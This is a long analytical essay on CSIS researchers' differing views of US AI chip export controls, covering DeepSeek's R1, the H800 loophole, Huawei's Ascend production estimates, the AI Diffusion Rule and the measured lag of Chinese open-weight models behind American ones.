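# CSIS on DeepSeek, the AI Diffusion Rule and Control of Computing Power

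## Chip export controls, DeepSeek and the CSIS authors who wrote about them

US export controls on AI chips require companies to get a government licence before they send certain advanced processors, or the machines for making them, to China and other listed countries. The Biden administration introduced the controls in October 2022, largely to slow China's progress in AI. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones, and people began to argue over whether the controls had failed. Several researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, came to different conclusions on that question. Some of them also wrote about the AI Diffusion Rule, a measure from late in Biden's term that extended chip controls to most of the world. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, before companies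 had to comply.

### Why AI depends on computing power

A model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights. A computer goes through enormous amounts of text, repeatedly comparing the model's predictions with the words that actually come next and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. Inference is running the finished model to answer someone's question. Both use computing power ("compute" for short), but a developer pays for training before it has anything to sell, while inference costs money every time someone uses the model.

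Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, belongs to a generation of models that took about 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to Barath Harithas in *The AI Diffusion Framework*. Nvidia's H100, the chip that became the industry's standard for comparison, performs about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, by the figure Harithas uses in *Securing the AGI Laurel*. At that rate, one H100 would need about 80 years to train such a model, so developers split the work across thousands of chips. Harithas estimates that GPT-4 took roughly 25,000 and cites expert estimates that a single frontier model could need millions by 2030.

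The chips in question are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. Chips in a cluster constantly exchange results, so their usefulness depends on the speed of the links between them (the "interconnect") as well as their own speed. It also depends on memory, and inference in particular needs a lot of memory bandwidth because the system keeps fetching data while users query it, as the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation notes. High-bandwidth memory provides this by stacking memory chips next to the processor. *Where the Chips Fall*, by Harithas and Andreas Schumacher, puts the gain at more than 130-fold, from 25 gigabytes a second with ordinary memory to 3.35 terabytes a second.

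Inference uses a growing share of this hardware. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang estimated in February 2024 that it made up 40 percent of the use of the company's chips, up from about 10 percent around 2016. Barclays expected it to reach 70 percent of AI compute demand by 2026. Gregory Allen (2025) cites both estimates in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, the longest of the CSIS papers on the subject. Inference's share matters for export controls because a country that can train a good model may still lack the chips to serve it to hundreds of millions of people.

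Allen writes that better algorithms and better training data improve models, as does more compute. He cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that computing resources were growing 4.6-fold a year and algorithms were improving 3-fold, for a combined gain of about 13.8-fold. Chip export controls target computing resources, whereas DeepSeek's advances were in algorithms. Much of the disagreement at CSIS is about how far a lab that is short of chips can compensate with better methods when rivals with more chips can adopt the same methods.

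### A supply chain with few suppliers

Export controls work only if buyers can't easily get the product elsewhere. They would be hopeless for wheat but are much better suited to advanced chips, because several stages of chip production have only one or two companies worth buying from.

Nvidia, a Californian firm, designs the leading AI chips and has an estimated 90 percent of the world market, by Allen's account. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which builds chips to other firms' designs, manufactures them. TSMC needs lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns, which fit more computing into each chip. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them. No EUV machine has legally gone to China.

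Other parts of the chip supply chain also depend on a few companies. Harithas and Schumacher report that three companies made essentially all the high-bandwidth memory sold in 2023: SK Hynix with 53 percent, Samsung with 38 and Micron with 9. Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and the German-owned Siemens EDA lead the market for chip-design software. American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA supply much of the equipment for etching wafers, depositing materials on them and inspecting the results.

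China can make some advanced chips without EUV machines. SMIC, its most advanced chipmaker, has none, yet Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone appeared in 2023 with an SMIC processor of the 7-nanometer generation, well past the 14/16-nanometer limit set by US controls. ("Nanometer" labels name manufacturing generations, and smaller numbers mean more advanced ones.) SMIC had used older deep ultraviolet machines and split each fine pattern into several coarser exposures, a slow and expensive method that TSMC had also once used.

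Several of these companies are not American. Washington can reach them partly through its "foreign direct product" rules, which claim authority over goods that foreign plants make with US technology, and partly through diplomacy, which depends on allied consent. In March 2023, for example, the Dutch government agreed to restrict ASML's best deep ultraviolet machines as well.

### How a licence requirement works

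The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes these rules, decides on licence applications and pursues violators. It controls "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and chips are one category among hundreds. Allen puts BIS's staff at fewer than 600 and its budget at just under $200 million.

A company that wants to export a chip first checks it against the technical limits in the rules, then considers the destination, the buyer and the intended use. If the export needs a licence, the company applies to BIS, which decides whether to grant one. BIS applies a "presumption of denial" to some destinations and buyers, which Harithas describes as an automatic "no". BIS also keeps an Entity List of named organisations. Sales to them need a licence even for goods that other buyers could get without one.

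A country-wide control covers every buyer in China, while an end-user or end-use control covers only particular companies or purposes, so a seller may have to rely on what the customer says about itself. One Chinese firm can then legally buy a machine and pass it to another that isn't allowed to buy it, which Allen reports has happened with chipmaking equipment.

US pressure on Chinese technology companies began before the AI controls. China had adopted a national policy for its semiconductor industry in 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), and in 2019 the first Trump administration stopped American companies from supplying Huawei without a licence. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment for China also go back to 2019, as the Center for a New American Security (2025) recounts. The controls aimed at AI then came in four rounds:

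- On 7 October 2022 BIS restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed, together with design software, chipmaking machines and the components of those machines. Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell (2025), in *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, summarise the purpose: to impair Chinese AI and supercomputing, and to keep China from designing and making advanced chips or building the tools itself.
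- On 17 October 2023, a date that CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* gives, BIS tightened the rules. It dropped the interconnect test and added one for processing performance relative to chip area. The purpose was to stop sales of chips such as the H800, which Nvidia had built to fit under the 2022 limits. BIS also extended restrictions to 43 more countries, to make rerouting harder.
- In December 2024 BIS banned sales of advanced high-bandwidth memory to China, added 140 companies to the Entity List and claimed authority over more foreign-made equipment. Harithas and Schumacher describe the aim as exploiting a weakness in memory, where Huawei still depended on Samsung, while closing routes through overseas factories and little-known affiliates.
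- In January 2025 BIS issued two rules. The AI Diffusion Rule set conditions on AI chips for most of the world and on the weights of some models, to keep chips from leaking to China through third countries and to keep the most advanced training in the United States and among close allies. The Foundry Rule of 15 January limited who could order advanced chips from manufacturers such as TSMC, because Huawei had been ordering them through shell companies.

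BIS wrote the later rounds of export controls largely to close gaps that Nvidia, Huawei or smugglers had found in the earlier ones. The CSIS authors disagree over whether this means that the controls need better drafting and more inspectors, or that gaps will keep opening however carefully officials draft them.

### January 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration and a few days after BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The company was less than two years old and belonged to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund. Allen later judged DeepSeek's January models comparable to the best American models of the previous summer in his testimony to Congress, *DeepSeek: A Deep Dive*. That put the company about half a year behind, much closer than many people in Washington had assumed a Chinese lab could get.

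By 27 January DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent that day, a loss in market value that Allen puts at more than $600 billion. Investors had seen reports that DeepSeek trained its models for a few million dollars, a figure that covered only part of the cost, and they feared AI companies would soon need far fewer chips.

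That fear does not look well founded, and two CSIS authors who disagree about export controls said so at the time. Yasir Atalan, in *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, and Allen each cited Jevons' paradox, the observation that total use of a resource often rises when people can use it more efficiently. Allen had some early evidence, since Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon had announced hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on chips and data centers for 2025, nearly 50 percent more than in 2024, and the price of renting an H100 from Amazon had gone up. Nvidia's shares had mostly recovered by the time he published on 7 March.

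R1 also worried policymakers because DeepSeek published it with open weights, so anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained model, run it on their own machines and modify it. Its MIT License allows nearly any use. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of GPT and Claude private and let customers use the models only through services they control.

Some of R1's ability may also have come from OpenAI's models. On 29 January OpenAI told the *New York Times* that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had "inappropriately distilled" them. Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Developers routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. A competitor without access to the teacher's weights can do a simpler version by sending the teacher many questions and training on the answers, which export controls on chips do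 not directly prevent.

### CSIS and its authors

CSIS was founded in 1962 and has more than 275 full-time staff. It describes itself as bipartisan, and its *Ethics & Accountability* page lists the independence of its scholars among its founding principles. Allen testified that CSIS "does not take policy positions" and that the views he gave were his own. News coverage tends to miss this distinction between CSIS and its scholars. The headline of Lionel Lim's (2025) *Fortune* report on Allen's paper, *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have 'narrowed' AI gap with U.S., says CSIS*, attributed Allen's judgement to CSIS.

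The authors also worked in different parts of CSIS. Allen directed the Wadhwani AI Center after three years at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Aalok Mehta took over the Wadhwani post in November 2025. Harithas was a senior fellow in the Economics Program and Scholl Chair in International Business. Atalan was a data fellow at the International Security Program's Futures Lab. Shivakumar directed Renewing American Innovation, a program on industrial and research policy. Wessner was a senior adviser there, and Howell, a trade lawyer, was a consultant.

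James Lewis wrote *The End of Export Controls* during the Biden administration, and the essay does not discuss DeepSeek. Lewis, who ran the Strategic Technologies Program, was sceptical of export controls and had experience designing them. He had helped negotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement, the international agreement on exports of arms and dual-use goods.

Allen's report and Harithas's paper on the AI Diffusion Rule include nearly identical statements that general support to CSIS made the work possible and that no direct sponsorship contributed to it. The shorter commentaries by Atalan, Lewis and Shivakumar's team have no funding statement. CSIS promises on its *Financial Information* page to disclose any support for a specific project on the publication, so the lack of a statement should mean the commentaries had no such support.

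CSIS's general support comes from donors that include companies and governments. Amazon and the chip designer Qualcomm are each listed at $250,000 or more, and ASML at between $100,000 and $249,999. The United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are in the top bracket of government donors. The Wadhwani center started in April 2023 with $5 million from Romesh Wadhwani, a technology entrepreneur and CSIS trustee. Some of these donors have a large stake in chip policy, but their interests differ. For example, the US government imposed export controls that cost ASML sales. None of this is evidence that a donor shaped any of the papers, and their authors disagree with one another.

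Allen wants the United States to keep the controls and enforce them far better, especially against chip smuggling and Huawei's attempt to replace Nvidia in China. Shivakumar, Wessner, Howell and Lewis would rely less on chip controls because they expect Chinese firms to find ways around them. Atalan holds a milder version of this view. Harithas worries most about the countries in between, which he thinks the AI Diffusion Rule could push to build an AI industry beyond American control.

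## Gregory Allen's case that DeepSeek showed the need for better-enforced controls

In his report of 7 March 2025, Allen argues that DeepSeek did well partly because the first chip controls had a large loophole, and that it would probably have done even better without controls. He concludes that Washington should keep the controls and fix them. He expects both main tasks, stopping smugglers and holding back Huawei, to be extremely hard, and writes that export controls can "at best slow and disrupt" China's efforts.

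### Real gains, but on trend

In the week after R1 came out, some commentators called DeepSeek's results Chinese propaganda. Allen calls this simply false. Researchers at American universities had already reproduced some of the results, and American companies were adapting the methods for their own models. He does think the press overreacted. He told Congress that many users of free chatbots had never seen a model write out its reasoning, and that they liked it.

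Allen mainly argues that the efficiency gains were to be expected. Epoch AI's combined growth rate of 13.8-fold a year compounds to more than 36,000-fold over four years, compared with four- or eight-fold under Moore's law (the doubling of chip performance roughly every two years). Allen admits that this is a very rough calculation, but he argues that with a trend that steep, some lab was going to publish a much cheaper model around the start of 2025. He was surprised that a Chinese lab did it, with a technical team that had trained almost entirely in China.

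Because of the same figures, Allen expected chips to matter more over time. A lab that improves its algorithms 3-fold a year without adding chips gets 9 times better in two years, while one that also adds chips at the current rate gets about 190 times better. DeepSeek published nearly all its methods, so American labs could copy them and run them on far more hardware, but DeepSeek could not copy the hardware. Allen therefore expected the controls to hurt China most later, when computing power grew by another ten or a hundred times.

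### The $5.576 million figure

The well-known training cost of $5.576 million comes from DeepSeek's paper on V3, the model R1 was built on. DeepSeek reported using 2,788,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s and assumed a price of $2 per chip-hour.

According to Allen, this figure covers only the final, successful pretraining run, as DeepSeek stated clearly in its paper. It excludes the cost of the hundreds of experiments from which DeepSeek learned how to do the run, the fine-tuning afterwards, answering users' questions and buying the machines. The chip consultancy SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous sources, reported that DeepSeek and its parent High-Flyer had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation and had spent $1.63 billion on servers. High-Flyer had been buying chips for years. The *Financial Times* reported that it owned more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s by mid-2022, before the controls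 began, and that only four other Chinese companies had that many.

The popular comparison of $5 million in China with hundreds of millions in America compares the cost of one training run with the cost of whole development programmes. DeepSeek was efficient, but it was also well resourced.

### The H800 loophole and weak enforcement

The October 2022 rule restricted only chips that exceeded its limits on both processing power and interconnect speed, so Nvidia could legally sell a chip that exceeded only the processing limit. Allen's government sources told him that officials had foreseen such a chip but assumed Nvidia would need years to design it. The officials expected that Chinese buyers would have to use the V100, a much weaker chip from 2017, in the meantime.

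Nvidia needed far less time. Its chips contain electrical fuses that let the company switch off a faulty part without throwing away the whole chip. Nvidia blew fuses on A100s it had already made, which cut their interconnect speed to a legal level without reducing their processing power, and sold them as the A800. The H800, a version of the H100, took minor re-engineering.

Former officials told Allen that the administration understood the problem by December 2022, but BIS did not close the loophole until October 2023. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China over the twelve months the loophole was open, though that figure includes chips with little use in AI. There was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling in that period because the legal chips were nearly as good as the banned ones.

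DeepSeek would have had a reason to lie about using H800s, since it was never legal to sell H100s in China. Allen mostly believes the company because of the analyst Ben Thompson's argument that many of DeepSeek's engineering tricks are just what someone would invent to get around slow links between chips. That makes it credible that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, but it doesn't rule out H100s elsewhere in its data centers.

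If Allen is right about this, R1 was mostly a test of a rule that BIS had replaced 15 months earlier. This part of his case is convincing. A lab can use chips for years after buying them, so a loophole keeps having effects long after officials close it.

Allen found the same sloppiness elsewhere in US export controls. A plan to ban sales of high-bandwidth memory to China leaked in August 2024, but the ban didn't take effect until December. Industry sources told him that Huawei used the gap to stockpile at least a year's supply, mostly from Samsung. Allen compares this to a government that debates whether to launch a surprise attack and then decides to attack without surprise. Smugglers were also copying the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China onto other machines to fool inspectors. In February 2025, the Trump administration's Justice Department disbanded a unit that prosecuted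 companies for breaking export controls. Allen thinks the worst option is strict rules with big loopholes and weak enforcement, because the United States then suffers nearly all the downsides of a tough policy and gets none of the strategic benefit.

### Did the controls make China more inventive?

Angela Zhang, a law professor, argued that the United States had "inadvertently spurred" Chinese innovation by limiting chip supply. Allen accepts a small part of this argument, agreeing that DeepSeek worked on the kinds of efficiency that suited the H800 because that was the chip it had.

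Allen replies that every leading lab was already looking for efficiency and had huge financial reasons to. High-Flyer was obsessed with it before the controls existed. This is a good answer, but a lab that is short of chips might still look harder for efficiency than one that isn't.

Allen also thinks it "entirely possible" that China would already be ahead if it had been free to buy advanced chips. Before the controls, Chinese firms were producing more AI patents than American firms and almost as many highly cited papers, and they were spending almost as much on data centers. He may be right, but the claim can't be tested, and patent counts are only a rough guide to who would have built the best language model.

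Allen's remaining reply is that Nvidia could sell every chip TSMC made for it, so any chip that went to China was one that another buyer, usually an American company, did not get. Larry Ellison of Oracle described a dinner at which he and Elon Musk begged Nvidia's CEO to take more of their money.

Allen's strongest evidence comes from DeepSeek's own CEO, Liang Wenfeng, who said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Liang also said that Chinese companies needed two to four times the computing power to get the same results. Allen attributes this to the use of H800s instead of H100s, which is hard to reconcile with his own account of the H800 as so close to the H100 that few people bothered to smuggle H100s.

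After R1's release, DeepSeek suffered outages and stopped taking new users. It blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thinks it ran out of computing power. He is probably right. However, OpenAI had to ration GPT-4.5 around the same time because it was short of GPUs, so a chip shortage in China is weak evidence about export controls unless it is worse than the shortage elsewhere.

### From secrets to data centers

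Allen doubts that American companies can keep their methods secret for long. When users asked early DeepSeek models what they were, the models often answered that they were ChatGPT. Allen considers this strong evidence that DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's outputs. Liang visited San Francisco in mid-2024 and met researchers he knew, including some at OpenAI. Hackers stole chip designs from Nvidia in 2022, and US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets.

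Lawsuits are unlikely to help much. When the American memory maker Micron accused a company in Fujian of theft, that company sued Micron in a local court, which blocked Micron from selling 26 products in China.

Allen worries about how AI development compares with drug development. A typical new drug costs about $2.4 billion to develop and very little to copy, and companies invest only because patents keep copies off the market for 20 years. AI labs have no comparable protection against Chinese rivals, so if frontier models are expensive to invent and cheap to imitate, the labs that invent them need some other advantage.

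Allen would focus on controlling data centers, because even a stolen model needs chips to run. With more chips, a company can serve more customers and have its model do more computation for each answer. Governments also have a better chance of controlling data centers than ideas that engineers discuss at parties. Allen therefore regards Huawei as a bigger threat than DeepSeek.

If copying is as easy as Allen believes, though, an advantage in chips may not give a country much of a lead in the quality of its best models. It should have a clearer effect on how many people the country's companies can serve.

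### How many chips could Huawei make?

Allen tried to estimate how many Ascend 910Cs, then Huawei's best AI chip, China could produce. Each 910C combines two processor dies, the rectangles of silicon that a factory cuts from a wafer. About 80 dies fit on a wafer, and his sources put SMIC's yield at 20 percent, so each wafer gives about 16 working dies.

SMIC was producing about 20,000 wafers of 7-nanometer chips a month and aimed for 50,000 by the end of 2025. It had been short of American etching, deposition and inspection tools. According to Allen's sources, it got them from two little-known Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, and from a Huawei plant. SiEn and Pensun had told American suppliers that they would make only older types of chips.

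At 50,000 wafers a month, SMIC would make 4 million dies. A fifth of them, 800,000, would work, enough for 400,000 Ascend 910Cs at two dies each. Allen's sources said 75 percent of those survived the step that joins the dies to their memory, which leaves 300,000 a month, or 3.6 million a year.

Huawei also had more than 2 million dies that its shell companies had ordered from TSMC. If all of them are usable, as Allen assumes, they would make a million 910Cs, or 750,000 after packaging losses. DeepSeek reportedly found that a 910C had about 60 percent of an H100's inference performance, so this stockpile alone could match roughly 450,000 H100s for inference. DeepSeek found the chip unattractive for training.

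| Source of dies | Dies | Working dies | 910Cs before packaging | 910Cs after packaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC, 20% yield, per month | 4,000,000 | 800,000 | 400,000 | 300,000 |
| SMIC, 40% yield, per month | 4,000,000 | 1,600,000 | 800,000 | 600,000 |
| TSMC stockpile, one time only | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 750,000 |

The SMIC rows are upper limits. Allen thought SMIC was unlikely to use all this capacity for AI chips, since Huawei also needs it for phones and other products.

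Almost every input comes from people Allen does not name. The 40 percent row reflects a *Financial Times* report of February 2025, which relied on two anonymous sources. Allen's sources told him the newspaper was wrong, and he suggests that it may have counted chips that worked only at reduced performance. Outsiders can't tell who was right, and the result differs by a factor of two depending on whose figure is used.

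### What Huawei actually made

Huawei's output in 2025 was far below these ceilings, with the whole year's production about equal to what Allen's arithmetic allowed for a single month. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) collects the main estimates. The US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year, and people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could have as many as 1.5 million dies but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it lacked high-bandwidth memory.

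Allen had also predicted that Huawei would have millions of Ascend chips "within the next year or two". That looks too high, or at least too early. In CFR's middle scenario, Huawei makes 400,000 chips in 2025 and a million in 2026. Even if Huawei made 800,000 in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, it would have produced only about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. CFR published the analysis to argue against selling better Nvidia chips to China, so it had a reason to play down Huawei, but its assumptions about Huawei's output are generous.

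According to the same analysis, TSMC made nearly 3 million dies for Huawei, and SMIC may have made few or none of the dies in Huawei's 910-series chips. If so, the yield estimates have a problem, because the number of finished Ascends is very weak evidence of SMIC's yield.

Memory was still a problem in 2026. Huawei raised the quoted price of its new Ascend 950DT by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to a Reuters report summarised in China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei brought forward some of its future chips at its September conference but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand. In late November, Downing (2026) found in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese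 memory maker was yet producing high-bandwidth memory in volume, although Huawei was shipping some of its own from a source it had not named.

Huawei can still do well as a business. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, describes the two firms as set to dominate China's AI servers as Nvidia retreats. They can do that without supplying enough chips to meet Chinese demand.

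Allen overestimated Huawei's output, but the reason for the shortfall supports his larger argument. The memory ban, which he criticized for coming months late, after Huawei had stockpiled memory chips, still became a serious bottleneck within about a year.

### Do chips for China come at America's expense?

Allen's claim about scarcity got a new test when the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. Exporters had to certify that the sales would not reduce supply for American customers. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, examined whether that could be true in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026).

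IFP found only weak evidence that selling Nvidia's existing stock of H200s to China would deprive Americans of anything, although some Americans might have bought the chips at the price offered to Chinese customers. Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025. Recorded sales of the H100 and H200 together had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, and most buyers wanted newer chips.

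New H200 production, by contrast, competes with Nvidia's newer chips for factory time, packaging and memory, and suppliers had sold all their high-bandwidth memory for 2026. IFP calculates that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 of the more powerful B200s, in which case the United States would lose 1.7 times as much processing performance as China gained. This assumes that memory makers can't expand supply at all, which is a bit extreme but was close to true in 2026.

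Nvidia disagreed, and a spokesperson told Reuters that the sales would have "no impact" on its ability to supply American customers, according to a statement reproduced by the investor site Fintool. Yet when Chinese orders stalled in early 2026, Nvidia moved TSMC capacity from the H200 to its next generation of chips, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by Asia Times, so the same capacity could evidently make either. Allen was right that selling China chips that Nvidia still has to make leaves fewer for other buyers, but he was wrong to treat every chip sold to China as a loss to someone else, since some were sitting unsold.

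### How large is the American lead?

Allen wrote that it was unrealistic to expect a US lead over China of "more than a year or two", however aggressive the controls. The best recent data on the gap compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is a reasonable proxy because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched each major open-weight model's score on a benchmark index. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind on 3 December, when it was still the best open model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

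Other measurements give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months on cybersecurity in October 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for. American labs may also have better unreleased models, which Raschka's method misses. The true gap is probably longer than 93 days.

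Still, all these figures are under a year, so Allen's upper limit has held. The evidence is weaker for his expectation that the controls would have more effect with each jump in computing power. If he was right, the gap should have started widening by now, nearly two years after R1. By Raschka's measure, it was shorter for Kimi K3.1 Pro than for R1, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the cyber gap had narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. The 17-benchmark analysis, however, found the smallest gap around the time of R1, which suggests that it has widened since.

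Chinese labs could be three months behind American ones whether or not the controls slowed them down. Without controls, they might have had several times as many chips and caught up with the Americans or passed them. They might also have stayed three months behind, because following a leader is much easier than overtaking one. The gap also reflects controls that smugglers evaded. Epoch AI cites a *Financial Times* report that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips between April and July 2025 alone.

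Benchmark scores also don't measure how many people a company can serve. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity.

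## The case made at CSIS for relying less on chip controls, and the evidence on it

Yasir Atalan had expected that sort of shortage, writing soon after DeepSeek released R1 that chip controls would probably keep Chinese companies from offering AI services around the world, however cheaply they trained their models. He did not think controls could stop Chinese engineers from finding better methods. Other CSIS authors were more sceptical of the controls. Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell called them "at best a short-term palliative", and James Lewis wanted to let American companies sell chips to China.

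Atalan disagreed with some commentators who had called R1 a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Chinese labs used American chips and research, whereas Soviet engineers had built Sputnik largely without American help. Launching the first satellite was also a single event, while AI labs keep overtaking and copying one another. DeepSeek had published R1's weights, so American start-ups could build on the model too.

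Atalan wanted tax credits for investment in open-source AI, and more support for cheap, specialised applications alongside the most advanced models. He asked for "more detailed and targeted" export controls in place of blanket ones, and objected to the AI Diffusion Rule's limits on a middle tier of about 150 countries. He didn't say which chips or buyers targeted controls would cover, so it is hard to tell how far he would loosen the controls on China itself. He also wanted better enforcement against the black market, so his position is closer to Allen's than his criticism of the controls suggests.

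### Small chips and heavy machines

Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell argued in spring 2025 that governments have a decent chance of controlling chipmaking machines, because the machines are heavy, come in small lots and are hard to install and maintain. They saw chips as harder to control because they are tiny and factories make them by the million.

For the same reason, the three authors reject the comparison with the Cold War, when the United States kept a lot of technology from the Soviet Union. That technology changed slowly and was often bulky, like aircraft engines. Illicit shipments were also easier to spot because American trade with the Soviet Union was mostly grain. American and Chinese supply chains are now thoroughly entangled, and China, which once struggled to copy American information technology, now invents its own.

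They accept that the first controls hurt China, where prices of some chips jumped and companies cut jobs. But American and allied firms lost sales that pay for research, and with fewer people in China, they reportedly found it harder to keep track of Chinese rivals.

The evidence on lost sales is reassuring so far. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined research spending, patents and earnings calls at 30 leading American and allied chip companies since 2017 and found no substantial evidence of harm. One likely reason is that demand moved elsewhere. In July 2024, ASML's finance chief told analysts that the company forecasts sales from world demand for wafers, whichever country makes them.

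Some of the evidence for Chinese breakthroughs is weak. The paper lists R1 among new Chinese approaches to chip design and production, although R1 is a language model that DeepSeek built with Nvidia chips. It also cites a Peking University team's announcement of a transistor 40 percent faster than TSMC's 3-nanometer devices, using 10 percent less energy. But a laboratory device is far from mass production, which is where China has trouble. Memory is a better example. China's share of the world memory market rose from almost nothing to 5 percent in five years, though that is ordinary memory and not the high-bandwidth kind that Huawei lacks.

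Lewis argues for selling China chips but not the machines that make them. He thinks the agreement with Japan and the Netherlands on chipmaking equipment set China back by years, while restrictions on the chips themselves have only made China try harder to replace them.

Lewis argues mainly from the history of export controls. In the 1980s, a Japanese firm sold the Soviet Union machine tools that helped it build quieter submarines. The US government responded with controls so tight that most American toolmakers went out of business. When it blocked exports of satellites and their parts, European companies developed their own components, and American suppliers permanently lost market share. American software makers were losing ground to foreign competitors until the government lifted its limits on strong encryption in 1999. In the early 2000s, officials talked of keeping China "two generations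 behind" in computer processors, and Lewis believes this helped inspire China to build a chip industry.

These harms are real, but in the satellite and encryption cases, buyers could get something comparable elsewhere. A Chinese AI company can turn to Huawei, but Huawei can't make enough chips. Lewis also says that people who worry about China using advanced chips for AI misunderstand the technology, but he seems wrong about this. In his December testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen (2025) quotes a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business who called the shortage of graphics cards and computing resources "the most severe problem". DeepSeek's CEO had said much the same.

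Allen and Lewis agree on controls on chipmaking equipment. Allen calls them the most important controls the United States has. SMIC reportedly ordered an EUV machine in April 2018 and never got it, and Allen notes that the company has been stuck at 7 nanometers for years. In CFR's *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), Chris McGuire expects Congress to go further by the end of the year and pass the MATCH Act, which would stop ASML from selling China any immersion lithography machines, the best of the older deep ultraviolet type.

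### Wessner's view in 2026

Wessner has kept his main argument and softened the wording. In his April testimony to a House subcommittee, *Computing Power and Competition* (Wessner 2026), he called export controls "an important tool" that cannot be the "sole pillar" of American chip policy. In his September CSIS report, *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner 2026), he argues that controls can delay China but can't secure a lasting American lead, and recommends combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation. Allen would find little to object to in that position, since he never expected controls to do more than slow China down.

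Wessner has become more pessimistic about controls on chipmaking machines, though. In 2025 he and his co-authors treated these machines as the goods that controls could plausibly stop. In April 2026 he told the House that Chinese firms had made substantial progress in overcoming the controls on equipment and materials, and could now make chips "close to the leading edge". This is hard to reconcile with Huawei's low output. A factory may be able to make a few advanced chips long before it can make them cheaply and in the volume that AI companies need.

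Wessner's remedies include more electricity for chip factories, faster permits, green cards for foreign science and engineering graduates, and a chip investment tax credit at least as large as today's. Many of these sound sensible, but the United States could adopt all of them and keep the controls. The case for investing at home is an argument against the controls only if the controls do harm, for instance by speeding up the growth of China's chip industry.

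### Did the controls cause China's drive for self-sufficiency?

Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell rely on Huawei's history. The first Trump administration cut the company off from American technology in 2019, and it seemed headed for permanent decline. By 2024 it was selling new products with advanced chips, and its Pura 70 phones contained 33 Chinese components and only 5 foreign ones. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, which the three published in March 2026, argues that the controls limit China's access to the best technology in the short term but are "inadvertently catalyzing" a more urgent and ambitious effort to replace it.

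Allen tells the same history differently. Huawei launched a 7-nanometer phone processor in August 2018, within weeks of Apple's, and a 7-nanometer AI chip in 2019, the year before Nvidia did. The Chinese government had told its agencies and many state companies to get rid of foreign technology within three years, so Huawei was about to have a huge captive market. Then the 2020 controls cut off its supply from TSMC, and it couldn't meet the demand.

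Huawei therefore went from being level with Apple and slightly ahead of Nvidia to being well behind both. Counting the parts in a Pura 70 shows how much of the phone is Chinese, but little about how good the chips are or how many Huawei can make. Allen's history is more useful for judging whether the controls worked.

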